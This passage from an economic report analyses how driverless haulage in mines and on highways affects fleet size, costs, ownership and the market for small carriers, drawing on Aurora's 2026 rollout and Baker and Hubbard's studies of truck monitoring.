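| Roy Hill iron ore mine, Western Australia | 78 |
| Suncor oil sands, Canada | 91 |
| Largest mine using EACON's system, China | 566 |

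The first four examples show that small fleets are technically possible, but not that they are profitable. Caterpillar (2025) describes the Luck Stone project as a way to learn how to manage smaller operations, and Caterpillar may be bearing some of the cost. The Havana Pit fleet is a first batch that the partners may expand.

Supervision is harder to spread over a small fleet. CiDi has claimed that one person can oversee about 100 trucks, but four trucks still need someone to watch them. Watching four trucks around the clock would take more than one person per truck, so the review's figure of under 0.8 people per truck can't apply to a fleet that small. Luck Stone's trucks don't run 24 hours a day. On a single shift, the quarry would replace four drivers with at least one controller, unless somebody could watch the trucks while doing another job.

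China offers better evidence that small fleets can be worthwhile, because it has so many of them. CNMRA counted about 4,100 driverless trucks delivered to over 130 mining areas by around 2025. Coal mines made up about half of the areas and took 80% of the trucks. The metal mines, quarries and other non-coal sites therefore averaged only about 13 trucks each, far below 70. Some of those were test vehicles, and government policy encouraged the purchases, so some sites may not have made a profit.

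### Smaller trucks and retrofit kits

Mines use enormous trucks partly to save on drivers. Another reason, given in *Think small* (Vogt, 2025), is that a ramp can take only so many trucks a day and widening it is very expensive. Autonomy weakens the first reason. Six to eight of the 40-tonne trucks that Rio Tinto has tested with the manufacturer Scania carry as much as one ultra-class truck. With drivers, at 4.5 workers per truck, the smaller trucks would need 27 to 36 workers, compared with 4.5 for the ultra-class truck. With autonomy, at 0.8 workers per truck, they would need about 5 or 6.

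Small mines can't keep a 300-tonne truck busy, so they have always paid more in wages per tonne, and removing the driver saves them more per tonne. A small mine might therefore gain more from autonomy than a large one if its fixed site cost is low enough. Vogt thinks large operations are unlikely to switch to many small trucks soon, but sees a good case for automating small trucks at small mines. One example is a planned mine limited to daytime work because of its neighbors, where quiet electric trucks might be able to run at night.

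Smaller trucks also complicate any threshold based on the number of trucks. A quarry that replaces five large trucks with fifteen small ones still spreads the cost of its network and control room over the same tonnage.

Suppliers are now selling to these smaller sites. Carmeuse, a lime producer, agreed in May 2026 to automate its fleet of Caterpillar's 90-tonne trucks at a Michigan quarry (Caterpillar, 2026). Heidelberg Materials has ordered a driverless system for an Australian quarry from the equipment maker Epiroc (Cassels, 2026, *Epiroc to deploy LinkOA for driverless haulage at Australian quarry*). The quantities are still very small. Volvo's autonomous trucks had moved 3 million tonnes in mining and similar work by September 2026 (Cassels, 2026, *Volvo crosses 3M tonnes of autonomous haulage*), while Komatsu's customers have moved 11.5 billion tonnes.

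A retrofit kit lowers the cost per truck by adding sensors and controls to trucks the mine already owns. Roy Hill converted its existing trucks this way, and its 78 trucks have moved more than 500 million tonnes, according to The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026). Pitts (2026) cites industry projections that retrofits will take about 30% of the market at existing mines by the end of the decade. Kits that work with several makes also help small firms that bought their trucks secondhand, and they weaken Komatsu's and Caterpillar's hold over their customers. Retrofitting doesn't remove the site cost, since a retrofitted truck still needs the map and the network.

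### Contractors

Many mines hire a contractor to do the digging and hauling. Grant Thornton (2025) describes Australian contractors as suppliers of labor, equipment and expertise. Autonomy removes much of the need for that labor, so an owner might buy the trucks, pay an autonomy supplier for the driving system and do without the contractor.

Site costs are a second problem, because a contractor that pays for a network and a control room can't recover the installation cost after it leaves. Suppose the setup costs $6 million and the contractor runs 20 trucks. Over a five-year contract, that is $60,000 per truck per year, but over two years it is $150,000. An owner who expects to mine for 20 years can spread the cost over much more time. This probably favors owners that install the system themselves, or contractors large enough to win long contracts.

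So far, at least some contractors have adapted. Thiess, which has 1,200 haul trucks according to North American Mining, has run autonomous equipment for close to 15 years, one of its executives told Medianet. It is working with EACON at Havana Pit on retrofitted trucks, which it hopes will reduce the capital needed for autonomy. In China, the contractor Mengdong Mining Construction ordered 100 driverless trucks from CiDi. A subsidiary of China Railway 19th Bureau Group, a construction company with mining operations, has become an autonomy supplier itself.

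EACON, the largest supplier in the market, has moved away from doing the contractor's job. It provides about 600 of the trucks that use its system, while mining companies or their contractors provide the other 2,500, and it has been selling older trucks from its own fleet. This suggests that owning trucks is not the best part of the business. These examples all involve large firms, however, and a local contractor with a dozen old trucks may be losing work to them without appearing in any announcement.

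### Has autonomy changed who owns mines?

There is little sign that driverless haulage has concentrated mining. The first companies to automate were already among the world's largest miners, or about to be. Fortescue shipped its first ore in 2008, four years before it put Caterpillar's driverless trucks into commercial use. It grew by developing its own deposits and the railway to serve them. American mining was also highly concentrated long before driverless haulage existed.

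The quality of a deposit usually affects a mine's costs much more than the haulage method does. Suppose a copper mine spends $20 on each tonne of ore, including $8 on haulage, and recovers all the copper. If the ore is 0.5% copper, the mine spends $4,000 per tonne of metal. If autonomy cut haulage costs by 15%, that would fall to $3,760. Mining 0.6% ore without autonomy would lower it to $3,333. In this invented example, the richer ore saves almost three times as much as autonomy.

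A miner with low haulage costs also can't take a rival's ore the way a low-cost carrier can take a rival's freight. It can dig deeper, mine previously unprofitable rock, or buy the other mine. Buying makes sense only if the new owner can run the mine more cheaply than the current owner. But when the main costs belong to the site, the current owner can install the same system for about the same price. Roy Hill, which was not part of a group the size of Rio Tinto or BHP, got one of the world's larger driverless fleets.

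Small mines could still lose out if large mines cut their costs and raise output, because the price of the metal or coal would fall and small mines that can't afford to automate would be among the first to close. That effect has probably been weak outside China, where only a small share of large trucks is automated. It is more likely in China, where driverless models made up 16.1% of mining truck sales in 2025, up from 1.1% in 2021, according to Tiger Brokers' *Leading Autonomous Mining Vehicle Firm EACON Nears Hong Kong IPO* (2026). Chinese regulation might add to the pressure. Guidance issued in June 2026 requires mines with serious hazards or a record of major accidents to adopt "intelligent" systems, and a small mine probably couldn't spread that cost as well as a large one.

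Quarries are partly protected from distant competitors because crushed stone is too cheap to be worth carrying far. A small quarry competes mostly with others nearby, so a driverless iron ore mine in Australia doesn't affect its price. A larger quarry in the next town would be a greater threat if it could afford four driverless trucks and the small quarry could not.

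## Trucking: longer running hours, busy routes and terminals

Distance doesn't protect trucking companies from competitors the way it protects quarries. A carrier from Iowa can bid on a load in Texas as soon as it has a truck there, so a carrier with lower costs can take work from rivals nationwide. Besides saving drivers' wages, driverless trucks could create cost differences between carriers in two ways. They can run longer hours, which helps a carrier of any size if it can find enough freight. They also need terminals and repair crews along the route, which cost much less per load where traffic is heavy.

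### What longer hours are worth

The drive from Fort Worth to Phoenix is about 1,000 miles. Federal rules let a trucker drive for 11 hours and then require 10 hours off duty. At an average of 60 miles an hour, a lone driver covers 660 miles in 11 hours of driving, plus a half-hour break, then rests for 10 hours and drives the other 340 miles, which takes about 27 hours in total. A driverless truck could make the trip in about 17.

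The gain depends on the distance. Dallas to Houston is about 240 miles, so a driver can get there and back in one shift. Fort Worth to El Paso is 600 miles, which takes 10 hours at 60 miles an hour and almost 11 at 55. Trucking Dive (2025) reported that Aurora, the autonomy supplier furthest along on American highways, told investors this route is hard to staff and hard for one driver to finish in a day. Two drivers taking turns can keep a truck moving almost nonstop, but the carrier has to pay both.

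Forecasts of how much driverless trucks will run have been generous. McKinsey assumed that a driverless truck could run 20 hours a day, according to Land Line's *Pro-autonomous trucks report suggests bleak future for long-haul owner-ops* (2019), which would be 8,400 miles a week. Ptaszynska's *Automation in the trucking sector* (2020) forecast that utilization, the share of available time a truck spends on paid work, would rise from 50% to as much as 80%, or about 19 hours a day. Trucks that the carrier Werner ran with Aurora's system averaged more than 4,000 miles a week, according to AllInvestView's *Aurora Innovation Inc. Class A Common Stock*. That is about half what McKinsey assumed, but probably about double what a lone driver manages after weekly limits on working time and waits at loading docks.

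To see what the extra miles are worth, suppose a tractor costs $180,000 and wears out after a million miles. Its sensors and computers cost another $90,000, and the owner replaces them after three years because better ones have come out. Each year, interest costs $7,000, and insurance, licenses and parking cost $15,000.

| Cost per mile | With a driver, 100,000 miles a year | Driverless, 100,000 miles a year | Driverless, 200,000 miles a year |
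|---|---|---|---|
| Tractor | 18¢ | 18¢ | 18¢ |
| Interest | 7¢ | 7¢ | 3.5¢ |
| Insurance, licenses, parking | 15¢ | 15¢ | 7.5¢ |
| Sensors and computers | none | 30¢ | 15¢ |
| Total before wages and fuel | 40¢ | 70¢ | 44¢ |

In this invented example, running twice as far doesn't lower the tractor's cost per mile, because the tractor wears out with distance. The extra miles help mainly by spreading the cost of the sensors. A driverless truck that runs no further than a driven one costs 30 cents a mile more to own, which would use up much of the saving on wages.

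Real hardware might last longer than three years. Aurora (2026) says its second-generation kit is designed to last a million miles and should cost half as much as the previous one. But Aurora launched the new kit only about 14 months after its first commercial driverless trips, so the older kit could have become outdated long before it wore out.

Longer hours also lower the number of trucks a carrier needs to cover its fixed costs. The carrier in the earlier example, with $3 million a year in fixed costs, needed 30 trucks at 200,000 miles each, but would need 60 at 100,000 miles each. High utilization therefore helps small fleets, if they can achieve it.

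### Freight in both directions

A truck that runs twice as far needs twice as much freight, and half of that freight has to be for return trips. Suppose a driverless truck costs $1.50 a mile in total and a truck with a driver costs $2.00. If the driverless truck returns empty from every second trip, it drives 2,000 miles for every 1,500 it gets paid for. Its cost per paid mile rises to $2.00, the same as for a truck with a driver that is always full.

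At 4,000 miles a week, one truck on the Fort Worth to Phoenix lane needs four loads a week, two in each direction. A fleet of 50 needs 200. A large carrier can arrange its loads through yearly contracts with shippers, while a single owner can look for loads through brokers. McKinsey's *The US truckload industry seeks a road to the future*, an article from about 2017, lists such intermediaries among the reasons tiny carriers survive. So an owner can buy access to freight, though perhaps not to the best freight.

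A truck that arrives at three in the morning earns nothing until somebody loads it, unless the customer has left a full trailer ready to collect. Large carriers have the spare trailers this requires at both ends, but most owner-operators don't. Brokers could provide trailers through shared pools, which some were already exploring in September 2017, according to FreightWaves' *Most fleets will not survive the driverless truck revolution*.

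### What a route costs before the first load

Besides driving on the highway, truckers inspect the truck before leaving, drive the last few miles through town, and put out warning devices and call for help after a breakdown. A driverless truck needs other people or equipment for these tasks. In the arrangement that Ptaszynska calls exit-to-exit, a local driver takes the trailer from the customer to a yard beside the highway, a driverless tractor hauls it to a yard at the other end, and another local driver delivers it. In hub-to-hub operation, the driverless truck runs all the way between two freight depots, so it doesn't need the yards.

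Breakdowns are especially hard to handle without a driver. A stopped truck can block several lanes, and the law requires somebody to set out flares or their equivalent. Finding a substitute for this has been a major issue in Aurora's rollout, according to *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026). A 1,000-mile route also needs repair crews on call along its whole length, even if only one truck a day uses it.

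Suppose the terminals, inspectors and crews for the Fort Worth to Phoenix lane cost $40,000 a week. At 20 loads a week, that is $2,000 a load, far more than the $800 a driver would cost at 80 cents a mile, but at 800 loads it falls to $50. If the driving system costs 30 cents a mile to run, autonomy saves $500 a load on driving, so the route breaks even at 80 loads a week, or about 20 trucks.

Using local drivers raises the threshold. If each handover costs $150, two handovers cut the saving from $500 to $200 a load, and the route needs 200 loads a week, or 50 trucks. On the 240-mile run from Dallas to Houston, the saving on driving is only $120, so two handovers would wipe it out at any volume. It therefore matters whether the truck can drive to the customer's door. Aurora planned to start serving customers' sites directly in 2026, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Expands Driverless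 Network for Runs to Phoenix* (2026). That would first suit warehouses close to the highway, most of which probably ship a lot of freight.

These costs are tied to the route, as the cost of the radio network is tied to the mine, so 20 small carriers on one busy lane could together cover them even if a large carrier spread thinly over the country could not. Unlike a mine, a highway is open to everyone, but whether small carriers benefit depends on who runs the terminals and whether outsiders can use them.

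Small carriers could probably buy most of what a driverless truck needs. They already pay for roadside repairs by the call, though sensors need specially trained technicians. Terminals could charge by the truck for inspections, local drivers could charge by the load, and the autonomy supplier can monitor several carriers' trucks from one control room. Access to a yard beside the highway is less certain. A truck-stop chain or autonomy supplier that owned the yard would want to fill it with as many carriers' trucks as possible. A large carrier that built one for its own fleet could spread the cost by letting rivals in, but it would lose its advantage over them.

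### Deregulation in 1980 as a test

Trucking has been through a similar change before. Until 1980, a federal commission decided which trucking companies could haul which goods on which routes, and carriers set many of their rates jointly. The Motor Carrier Act of that year removed most of these controls. The act applied to two kinds of trucking that use the same highways and require the same drivers' licenses but have very different networks. In full-load trucking, a trailer filled with one customer's goods goes straight from sender to receiver. In part-load trucking, the carrier collects small shipments from many customers, sorts them at a terminal, sends them on in shared trailers and sorts them again at the other end.

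Part-load trucking became much more concentrated. Its ten largest carriers had 49% of the market in 1979 and 75% in 2012, according to McKinsey. Full-load trucking stayed fragmented, with 32,000 private carriers in 2012 and only 20% of the market held by the six largest in 2015. FreightWaves put the top ten's share at about 12% in 2017, probably because it counted a wider market. Railroads, which also have heavy fixed costs, went from 38 large companies in 1978 to seven by about 2017.

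Merger savings follow the same pattern. When Knight and Swift, two of the biggest full-load carriers, agreed to merge in 2017, they expected to save $150 million over three years, about 2.5% of the deal's value of more than $6 billion. McKinsey noted that this was well below the savings in some of the deals that reshaped part-load trucking and the railroads.

Deregulation is an imperfect experiment. Ten firms already held half of part-load trucking before the law changed, so terminals can't have been the effect of the law alone. The full-load figures cover different years and a different number of firms from the part-load figures. The top six full-load firms' share also rose, from about 14% in 2002 to 20% in 2015, or nearly half a percentage point a year. The part-load share rose by about 0.8 points a year, which is faster but not dramatically so.

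Even with those reservations, the comparison is the best available evidence that terminals concentrate trucking. It also gives a rough idea of how concentrated trucking might become. Ten equal firms with 75% of the market would contribute about 560 points to the HHI. Real shares are less equal, so the figure is higher, but still far below that of a monopoly.

A part-load carrier's terminals combine goods from many customers, so a carrier with too few customers sends out half-empty trailers. A driverless full-load carrier's highway yards would only pass on trailers that are already full. Carriers could share these yards without sharing customers, schedules or prices. If autonomy makes full-load trucking resemble part-load trucking, it will probably be because large carriers own the yards and keep other carriers out.

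### The forecasts of consolidation

The forecasters' best argument is that autonomy would free big carriers from having to hire so many drivers, and would add terminals and garages that favor large firms. Big carriers already buy trucks more cheaply, have denser networks and charge higher rates, yet their market share is small. In 2017, FreightWaves attributed this to the difficulty of hiring and keeping drivers. Annual driver turnover has often been close to or above 100%, according to the McKinsey report that Land Line covered. At 100% turnover, a carrier with 5,000 drivers has to hire 5,000 people a year just to stay the same size, while an owner-operator has to hire nobody.

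In an article from about 2017, McKinsey expected driverless technology to arrive in a decade or so and take another seven to ten years to spread. It expected costs to rise at first, so only the largest carriers would buy early. In a later report, which Land Line covered in January 2019, McKinsey expected a larger share of long-haul freight to move to big companies, because only they could build a network of garages or hire enough local drivers at the ends of the highway, and they would make better use of the data. It concluded that an industry in which about 90% of carriers have fewer than ten tractors "will come under pressure".

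Vehicle-tracking equipment, the 2017 article's example of technology that favors size, would be affordable even for a carrier with two trucks if it were sold by the truck. One operator spent more than $2.5 million fitting it to about 8,000 vehicles and $1.5 million a year on reporting, and cut its fuel bill by nearly $60 million a year. Per truck, that is roughly $310 to install and $190 a year to run, against $7,500 a year saved. The garages are a better argument that size helps, but a small carrier doesn't have to build a garage to use one.

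FreightWaves, by contrast, expected trouble for most existing fleets, including large ones, because their main skill is recruiting drivers. Technology companies, truck makers, brokers and big shippers could all take their place. It argued that a driverless truck might cost 70% less, so a shipper could haul its own goods one way, drive back empty and still save money. This is correct at 70%, since two trips at 30% of the old cost add up to 60%. At the 40% saving that McKinsey and Ptaszynska estimated, the two trips would cost 120% of the old price of one trip with a carrier that fills its trucks both ways. Shippers' private fleets would therefore need return loads too, unless the saving passes 50%.

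Ptaszynska's report focuses more on what small firms would do. She interviewed suppliers, truckers' associations and researchers, including Steve Viscelli, a sociologist who has also worked as a truck driver. Her scenarios include convoys with a driver in every truck, convoys with a driver only in the lead truck, exit-to-exit and hub-to-hub driving, and small delivery vehicles in cities. Long-haul carriers that couldn't afford the technology early might fail before it became cheap. Some of their owners would join larger firms and others would move to local haulage, and both groups would lose much of their revenue. A few might run highway yards, roadside repair services or freight-matching platforms. She estimated that 200,000 to 900,000 jobs in the United States, mostly in long-haul trucking, would be lost or displaced over 10 to 20 years or more.

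### What small carriers say

Owner-operators are skeptical that any of this will happen soon. In a mid-2025 survey of hundreds of readers by the trucking magazine Overdrive, 56% worried most about a disaster caused by an accident or a remote attack, and nearly a quarter thought one big accident would get driverless trucks banned (Overdrive's *Driverless-truck tech*). Several doubted that the trucks would get beyond highway driving. One asked who would check a flatbed load that worked loose, or handle the surge of liquid in a half-full tanker. Jim Edwards, who has long worked with the National Association of Small Trucking Companies, compared the first and last miles of a trip with a pilot's takeoff and landing, but he thought the technology might come faster than many people expect.

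The objections that flatbed and tanker freight is safe from automation seem right for now, but that is little help to an owner who hauls ordinary boxed goods between two warehouses. If many of those owners switch to flatbeds, they will compete with the people who already do that work and push down its rates.

One reader described a darker scenario in which automated fleets cut their rates, drive out small carriers and then raise prices. Raising prices would be difficult, because higher rates would attract new carriers with human drivers, as they did during the pandemic. After a decade or so without new drivers, this competition would weaken because fewer people would have the skill. Another reader suggested a more hopeful use of automation, a subscription that would let a solo owner-operator rest while the truck drove itself and so compete with two-driver teams. The owner-operator would keep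 the truck, the customers and the last-mile work.

### Driverless trucks on the road in 2026

Aurora began commercial driverless service in Texas in May 2025. Its progress since then has been real but small in scale.

| Date | State of Aurora's driverless service |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | 5 trucks, over 100,000 miles, 2 routes |
| December 2025 | 10 trucks, reduced early in 2026 |
| February 2026 | 10 routes validated |
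| June 2026 | 440,000 miles in total |
| July 2026 | second-generation trucks in service |
| End of 2026 | target of 200 trucks |

For much of this time an observer rode in the cab because the truck maker Paccar was concerned about prototype parts. The second-generation trucks, built on a different manufacturer's tractor, run with nobody at the wheel. They first ran between Dallas and Houston (Lockridge, 2026, *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*).

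Transport Topics lists five pairs of cities for Aurora's ten routes, so Aurora appears to count each direction separately. Three of the pairs, Fort Worth to El Paso, El Paso to Phoenix and Fort Worth to Phoenix, lie along a single corridor. This is the pattern we would expect from route density, because a terminal in El Paso can serve all three. The shared corridor also gives the first supplier to build up traffic there a cost advantage over the next one.

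The year-end target may be out of reach. In July, Aurora said that its contractor Roush would be building trucks at a rate of 1,000 a year by October. On November 10, a law firm announced an investigation on behalf of Aurora's shareholders after production delays and a 13% fall in the share price (Bleichmar Fonti & Auld LLP, *AUR Investor Notification*, 2026). Law firms often announce such investigations after a share price falls sharply, so this one is evidence of little beyond the delays.

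Other companies are further behind on highways. Kodiak moved from interstate freight to hauling sand in oil fields, where it had about 35 trucks in 2025, according to Paxton. By October 2026 its founder was talking about prioritizing highways, and that month Volvo and its partners launched a service in Texas (FleetOwner, *Autonomous notes*, 2026). Volvo plans to run without drivers from early 2027, using Aurora's system. Locomation, which developed convoys with a driver in the lead truck, has shut down. Both McKinsey and Ptaszynska had expected convoys to come first.

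McKinsey's timing was fairly accurate. It expected driverless trucks on interstates about seven to ten years after its report, in good weather and on suitable roads, and Aurora got there a little early. Ptaszynska expected commercial exit-to-exit driving between 2030 and 2035, which now looks late. The owner-operators' fear of a serious accident is harder to judge. Aurora reports no collisions caused by its system over 440,000 miles, but trucks with drivers have roughly two fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so that record is very weak evidence about the system's fatal crash rate.

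### Autonomy and the freight cycle

There are still too few driverless trucks to have measurably changed the size of American carriers. Even if Aurora had 200 trucks each running 4,000 miles a week, they would do the work of about 400 drivers working alone. At 1,000 new trucks a year, driverless trucks would take 21 years to reach 1% of the country's 2.1 million tractors.

The freight cycle has affected the number of small carriers far more than autonomy has. A boom had added about 156,000 one-vehicle carriers by 2022, and it ended before the first commercial driverless load. If small carriers are still leaving the industry, low freight rates and expensive trucks and insurance are much more likely reasons than autonomy, though the prospect of driverless competition might discourage a few people from buying a truck.

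The effect will be easier to find on particular routes than in national totals. A researcher could compare small carriers' share of full loads between Fort Worth and Phoenix with their share on similar long routes that have no driverless trucks, over the same months, since a freight recession would affect both. The comparison would have to allow for the slow growth of the largest full-load carriers, which began long before autonomy. It would also miss some of the harm, because drivers who lose work on the Phoenix run will look for loads elsewhere, and the lower rates they accept will hurt small carriers on the comparison routes.

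## Who owns a machine that nobody drives: purchase, subscription and hire

Small carriers that lose work on the Phoenix run could also own driverless trucks. How many do will depend partly on why truckers own trucks at all. A tractor is a very large investment for one person, and a big company can usually borrow more cheaply, so a driver who owns the truck must have some advantage that makes up for this.

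### Why some drivers own their trucks

The advantage of drivers owning their trucks is that they have a reason to take care of them, because they pay for the wear, according to Baker and Hubbard's *Contractibility and Asset Ownership* (2004). A truck lasts longest at a steady, moderate speed, but a driver may prefer to go fast and take longer breaks, and will still arrive on time. For decades, companies had little way of knowing which their drivers had done.

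The drawback of driver ownership is bargaining over return loads. A carrier often finds the return load only when the truck is about to arrive. A company driver can refuse that load only by quitting, far from home and without a truck, but an owner-operator can refuse it and drive away. Carriers may therefore avoid arranging urgent pickups for owner-operators, owner-operators may waste time looking for other loads to strengthen their position, and both sides spend time haggling.

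If this is right, owner-operators should be most common on long trips, which give a driver more chance to speed and then rest. They should also be common with trailers that rarely get a return load, such as logging and livestock trailers, because there is less to bargain over. A 1987 federal truck survey fits both predictions. Owners drove 21.1% of the tractors that usually worked more than 200 miles from base, compared with 11.8% of those that worked 50 to 200 miles away. They drove 18.1% of tractors with trailers that seldom find return loads, compared with 14.0% of the rest.

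### What happened when companies could watch their drivers

Baker and Hubbard found a better test in the spread of on-board computers. If drivers own trucks because nobody can see how they drive, cheap monitoring should make driver ownership less common. The simplest device, the trip recorder, cost about $500 and logged speed, braking and idling for the company to read when the truck came back. A tracking system cost $3,000 to $4,000. It logged the same data, reported the truck's position as it moved, and carried messages between driver and dispatcher. Almost no tractors had either device in 1987, and about 19% had one by 1992.

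The share of tractors that their owners drove fell from 14.6% in 1987 to 10.1% in 1992. To find out whether the computers were responsible, Baker and Hubbard used surveys from those two years, which covered 19,308 and 35,204 tractors. The surveys didn't follow the same trucks, so they grouped the tractors into 3,676 segments by home state, cargo, trailer and distance, for example long-distance hauls of food in refrigerated trailers by trucks based in California. They then compared the change in driver ownership with the spread of computers in each segment, which removes the effect of anything about a segment that stayed the same.

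The owner-operators' share fell most where computer use grew fastest. In the 426 segments that had both owner-operators and company drivers in both years, a rise in computer use from zero to 20% was associated with an 8% fall in the owner-operators' share, and a 15% fall on long hauls. The estimates from all segments are 13% and 17%. The share fell by about 30% overall, so by the 8% estimate, computers account for slightly more than a quarter of the fall.

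Something else might have driven both changes, so the study also used the type of cargo as an instrumental variable. Carriers of dangerous goods, for example, have extra reasons to install computers, but the cargo shouldn't affect the haggling over a return load in the same trailer. Computers account for about half of the fall under this method, and Baker and Hubbard's final estimate is one-fourth to one-half.

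There are reasons to be careful with that range. On short hauls the estimates had the opposite sign from the one expected, which the authors attribute to the mix of jobs within each segment. A simpler regression on all the segments found no clear effect. They explain this by noting that nearly half of the segments had no owner-operators in either year, so the share there could not fall. That is a fair point, but it means the result depends more on the statistical method than one would like.

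Fuel records offer some independent support. Among long-haul trucks with company drivers, those with trip recorders went about 0.29 miles further per gallon than those with no on-board computer. The gap was only about 0.13 among owner-operators. The difference between the two gaps suggests that monitoring made employees drive better, though it is only borderline significant. It was worth about $620 a year for a truck that ran 100,000 miles, with fuel at $1 a gallon.

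### Shippers' own fleets and hired carriers

On-board computers also affected whether manufacturers and retailers ran their own trucks. In *Make Versus Buy in Trucking*, a companion study from 2003, Baker and Hubbard added the 1997 survey and found that the two kinds of computer had opposite effects.

Shippers tend to run their own trucks when drivers also unload, sort and store the goods. These jobs are hard to supervise, because a driver can unload slowly and then speed to the next stop. A trip recorder shows how long each part of the trip took, which makes a private fleet easier to manage. A tracking system does this too, and also shows dispatchers where each truck is and when it will be free, which helps them find the next load. Hired carriers benefit more from this than private fleets do, because they have many customers to choose from.

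The estimates match this reasoning. Private fleets' share rose by about 2 points more in segments where trip recorders spread by 20 percentage points more. Replacing recorders with tracking systems on 20% of trucks was associated with a shift of about 3 points towards hired carriers. Because a tracking system does both jobs, its net effect was only about 1 point in the same direction. The effect of recorders appeared for packaged goods, which drivers often unload, but not for bulk or heavy goods, which they don't.

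The national figures moved the same way. Private fleets ran 50.1% of tractors in 1987, 54.6% in 1992, when recorders were popular, and 51.7% in 1997, by which time most new computers were tracking systems. In Baker and Hubbard's simplest estimate, computers account for about 1 point of the later fall. An instrumental-variable estimate is much larger but too noisy to rely on. Even deregulation in 1980 seems to have moved the private share by no more than 2 points.

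### Taking the driver out of the argument

A driverless truck is the extreme case of monitoring, because the driving system records everything it does and there is no driver to make personal detours or extend breaks. If Baker and Hubbard are right, owner-operators lose the advantage that made up for their higher borrowing costs, and a bank, a leasing company or a large carrier could own the truck just as well. The bargaining problem with drivers also disappears, because no driver can refuse the load.

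This inference goes well beyond the data, which are about human drivers in the 1990s and earlier. Autonomy would also remove only one reason for small-scale ownership. Some people buy a truck to work for themselves or because they know a local market that big carriers neglect, and neither reason requires them to drive.

The problem of care may also reappear between the carrier and the autonomy supplier. If the supplier earns a fee for every mile and the carrier pays for tires and brakes, the supplier has little reason to write software that reduces wear on them. The carrier can at least see the driving records, which a dispatcher in 1987 could not. Bargaining may reappear too, because the supplier could decline to serve a route or stop supporting an old truck.

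The 2003 study is harder to extend to driverless trucks. These trucks do not unload, so a shipper no longer gains from controlling how a driver divides the day. Finding the next load quickly also matters more when a truck is expensive and can run all night. Both changes favor hired carriers on the long highway stretch. But a shipper that disliked managing drivers might now find owning a fleet more appealing. Each trip will probably be split, with driverless trucks covering the highway and people still handling deliveries at the end. McLane, which distributes food to restaurants and shops, already sends some loads in Aurora's driverless trucks and keeps its own drivers for the last mile.

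### The contracts on offer in 2026

In 2026 Aurora owns its fleet. It bought its current International tractors and has a contractor fit them with sensors and computers, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work*. Customers pay Aurora to haul their trailers, which is the supplier-run model. From 2027 Aurora wants carriers to buy the trucks and subscribe to the driving system. Its executives gave target prices for both in July, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026).

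| | Supplier-run | Subscription |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora's target price | above $2.00 a mile | above $0.85 a mile |
| Who buys the truck | Aurora | the carrier |
| Who manages the truck | Aurora | the carrier |
| Who insures it | Aurora | the carrier, it seems |
| Who loses if its resale value falls | Aurora | the carrier |

Under the supplier-run model, Aurora also holds the operating authority, the federal permission to haul freight for hire. The prices are revenue targets, and contracts may differ, but the prices are consistent with Aurora's other figures. In its *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026), Aurora expects 200 trucks to bring in about $80 million a year. That is about $400,000 per truck, or 200,000 miles at $2.00 a mile.

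The $1.15-a-mile gap between the two prices has to cover the truck, fuel, repairs and insurance. In the earlier example, a tractor that ran 200,000 miles a year cost 29 cents a mile to own and insure, excluding its sensors. If fuel comes to 55 cents and repairs and tires to 20, the total is $1.04, and the carrier is 11 cents a mile better off with the subscription. A small carrier that pays 12 cents a mile more for the same things would do better to let Aurora run the truck.

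After a crash, the victims can sue the carrier that ran the truck, and the carrier or its insurer may then try to recover the money from the supplier if the software was at fault. How a subscription contract divides that risk matters most to a small firm, because one lawsuit could put it out of business. Small firms could also benefit, because insurers might base premiums on the safety record of the driving system, which is the same in every truck. A carrier with one truck would then pay about as much per mile as a carrier with a thousand.

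Resale risk is more immediate. Aurora plans to phase out its first-generation trucks, which began driverless work only in 2025. Under the supplier-run model, Aurora bears that risk. A subscriber would own a tractor with outdated sensors and would have to refit it or sell it as an ordinary truck.

If a carrier bought the driving system outright along with the truck, it would pay a large sum at the start and nothing per mile, which suits a firm with cheap credit and plenty of freight. It would still depend on the supplier for updates and remote monitoring. Suppliers have an obvious reason to prefer subscriptions. At 85 cents a mile and 200,000 miles a year, a carrier would pay Aurora $170,000 a year for each truck, nearly the $180,000 that the tractor cost in the earlier example. Over a million miles, it would pay $850,000 for the driving and $180,000 for the tractor.

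Kodiak has also sold its driving system to Atlas Energy Solutions, an oilfield sand supplier that owns its trucks. Such a buyer has its own steady freight and fairly fixed routes, so it carries less risk than a highway carrier that has to find loads.

Einride, a Swedish company, sells haulage directly to shippers, so its customers need no carrier. It is adding 500 of Tesla's electric trucks to serve Amazon and others, according to *Einride to add 500 Tesla Semis to autonomous electric fleet* (De Lombaerde, 2026), though many of them may well have drivers at first. Einride (2026) put the yearly value of its signed contracts at $167 million in November, up from $95 million at the end of June. Volvo's autonomous division does something similar with trucks that use Aurora's system. Its customers include the logistics company DSV, and it expects to have more than 300 driverless trucks by the end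 of 2027.

If these services grow faster than the subscription model, suppliers and truck makers could end up owning the fleets. Aurora says it is moving toward subscriptions instead. It told investors that customers want to own the trucks and that it expects every customer of the supplier-run services to start adding subscriptions in 2027 (*Q2 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). Analysts quoted by Trucking Dive consider subscriptions the more lucrative business for Aurora.

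### Who has signed up

The largest plan made public so far is from Hirschbach Motor Lines, a refrigerated carrier with more than 3,000 trucks. In April 2026 it signed a non-binding memorandum to buy 500 trucks with Aurora's system, with deliveries from 2027. The two firms expected to agree on final terms later in 2026. Aurora said the deal would cover 500 million driverless miles and be worth "hundreds of millions of dollars". That is a million miles per truck, the distance Aurora designs its current sensor kit to last. At 85 cents a mile, the deal would come to $425 million.

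By then Hirschbach had sent more than 2,000 loads with Aurora, covering over 800,000 miles. It plans to give the long highway runs to driverless trucks and the shorter trips to its drivers, so that they get home every day. In October, Auto24's *Ера далекобійників минає* (2026) reported that Charger Logistics also plans to buy up to 500 driverless trucks.

Much smaller carriers use Aurora too. Value Truck, which hauls freight across the Mexican border, started with Aurora on the Dallas to Laredo and Fort Worth to Phoenix corridors. Detmar Logistics hauls sand in West Texas between its yard in Midland and a mine in Monahans. Both started under the supplier-run model, which requires the least of them because Aurora provides the truck. However, none of the customers Aurora has named is an owner-operator.

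### A price per mile and the break-even fleet

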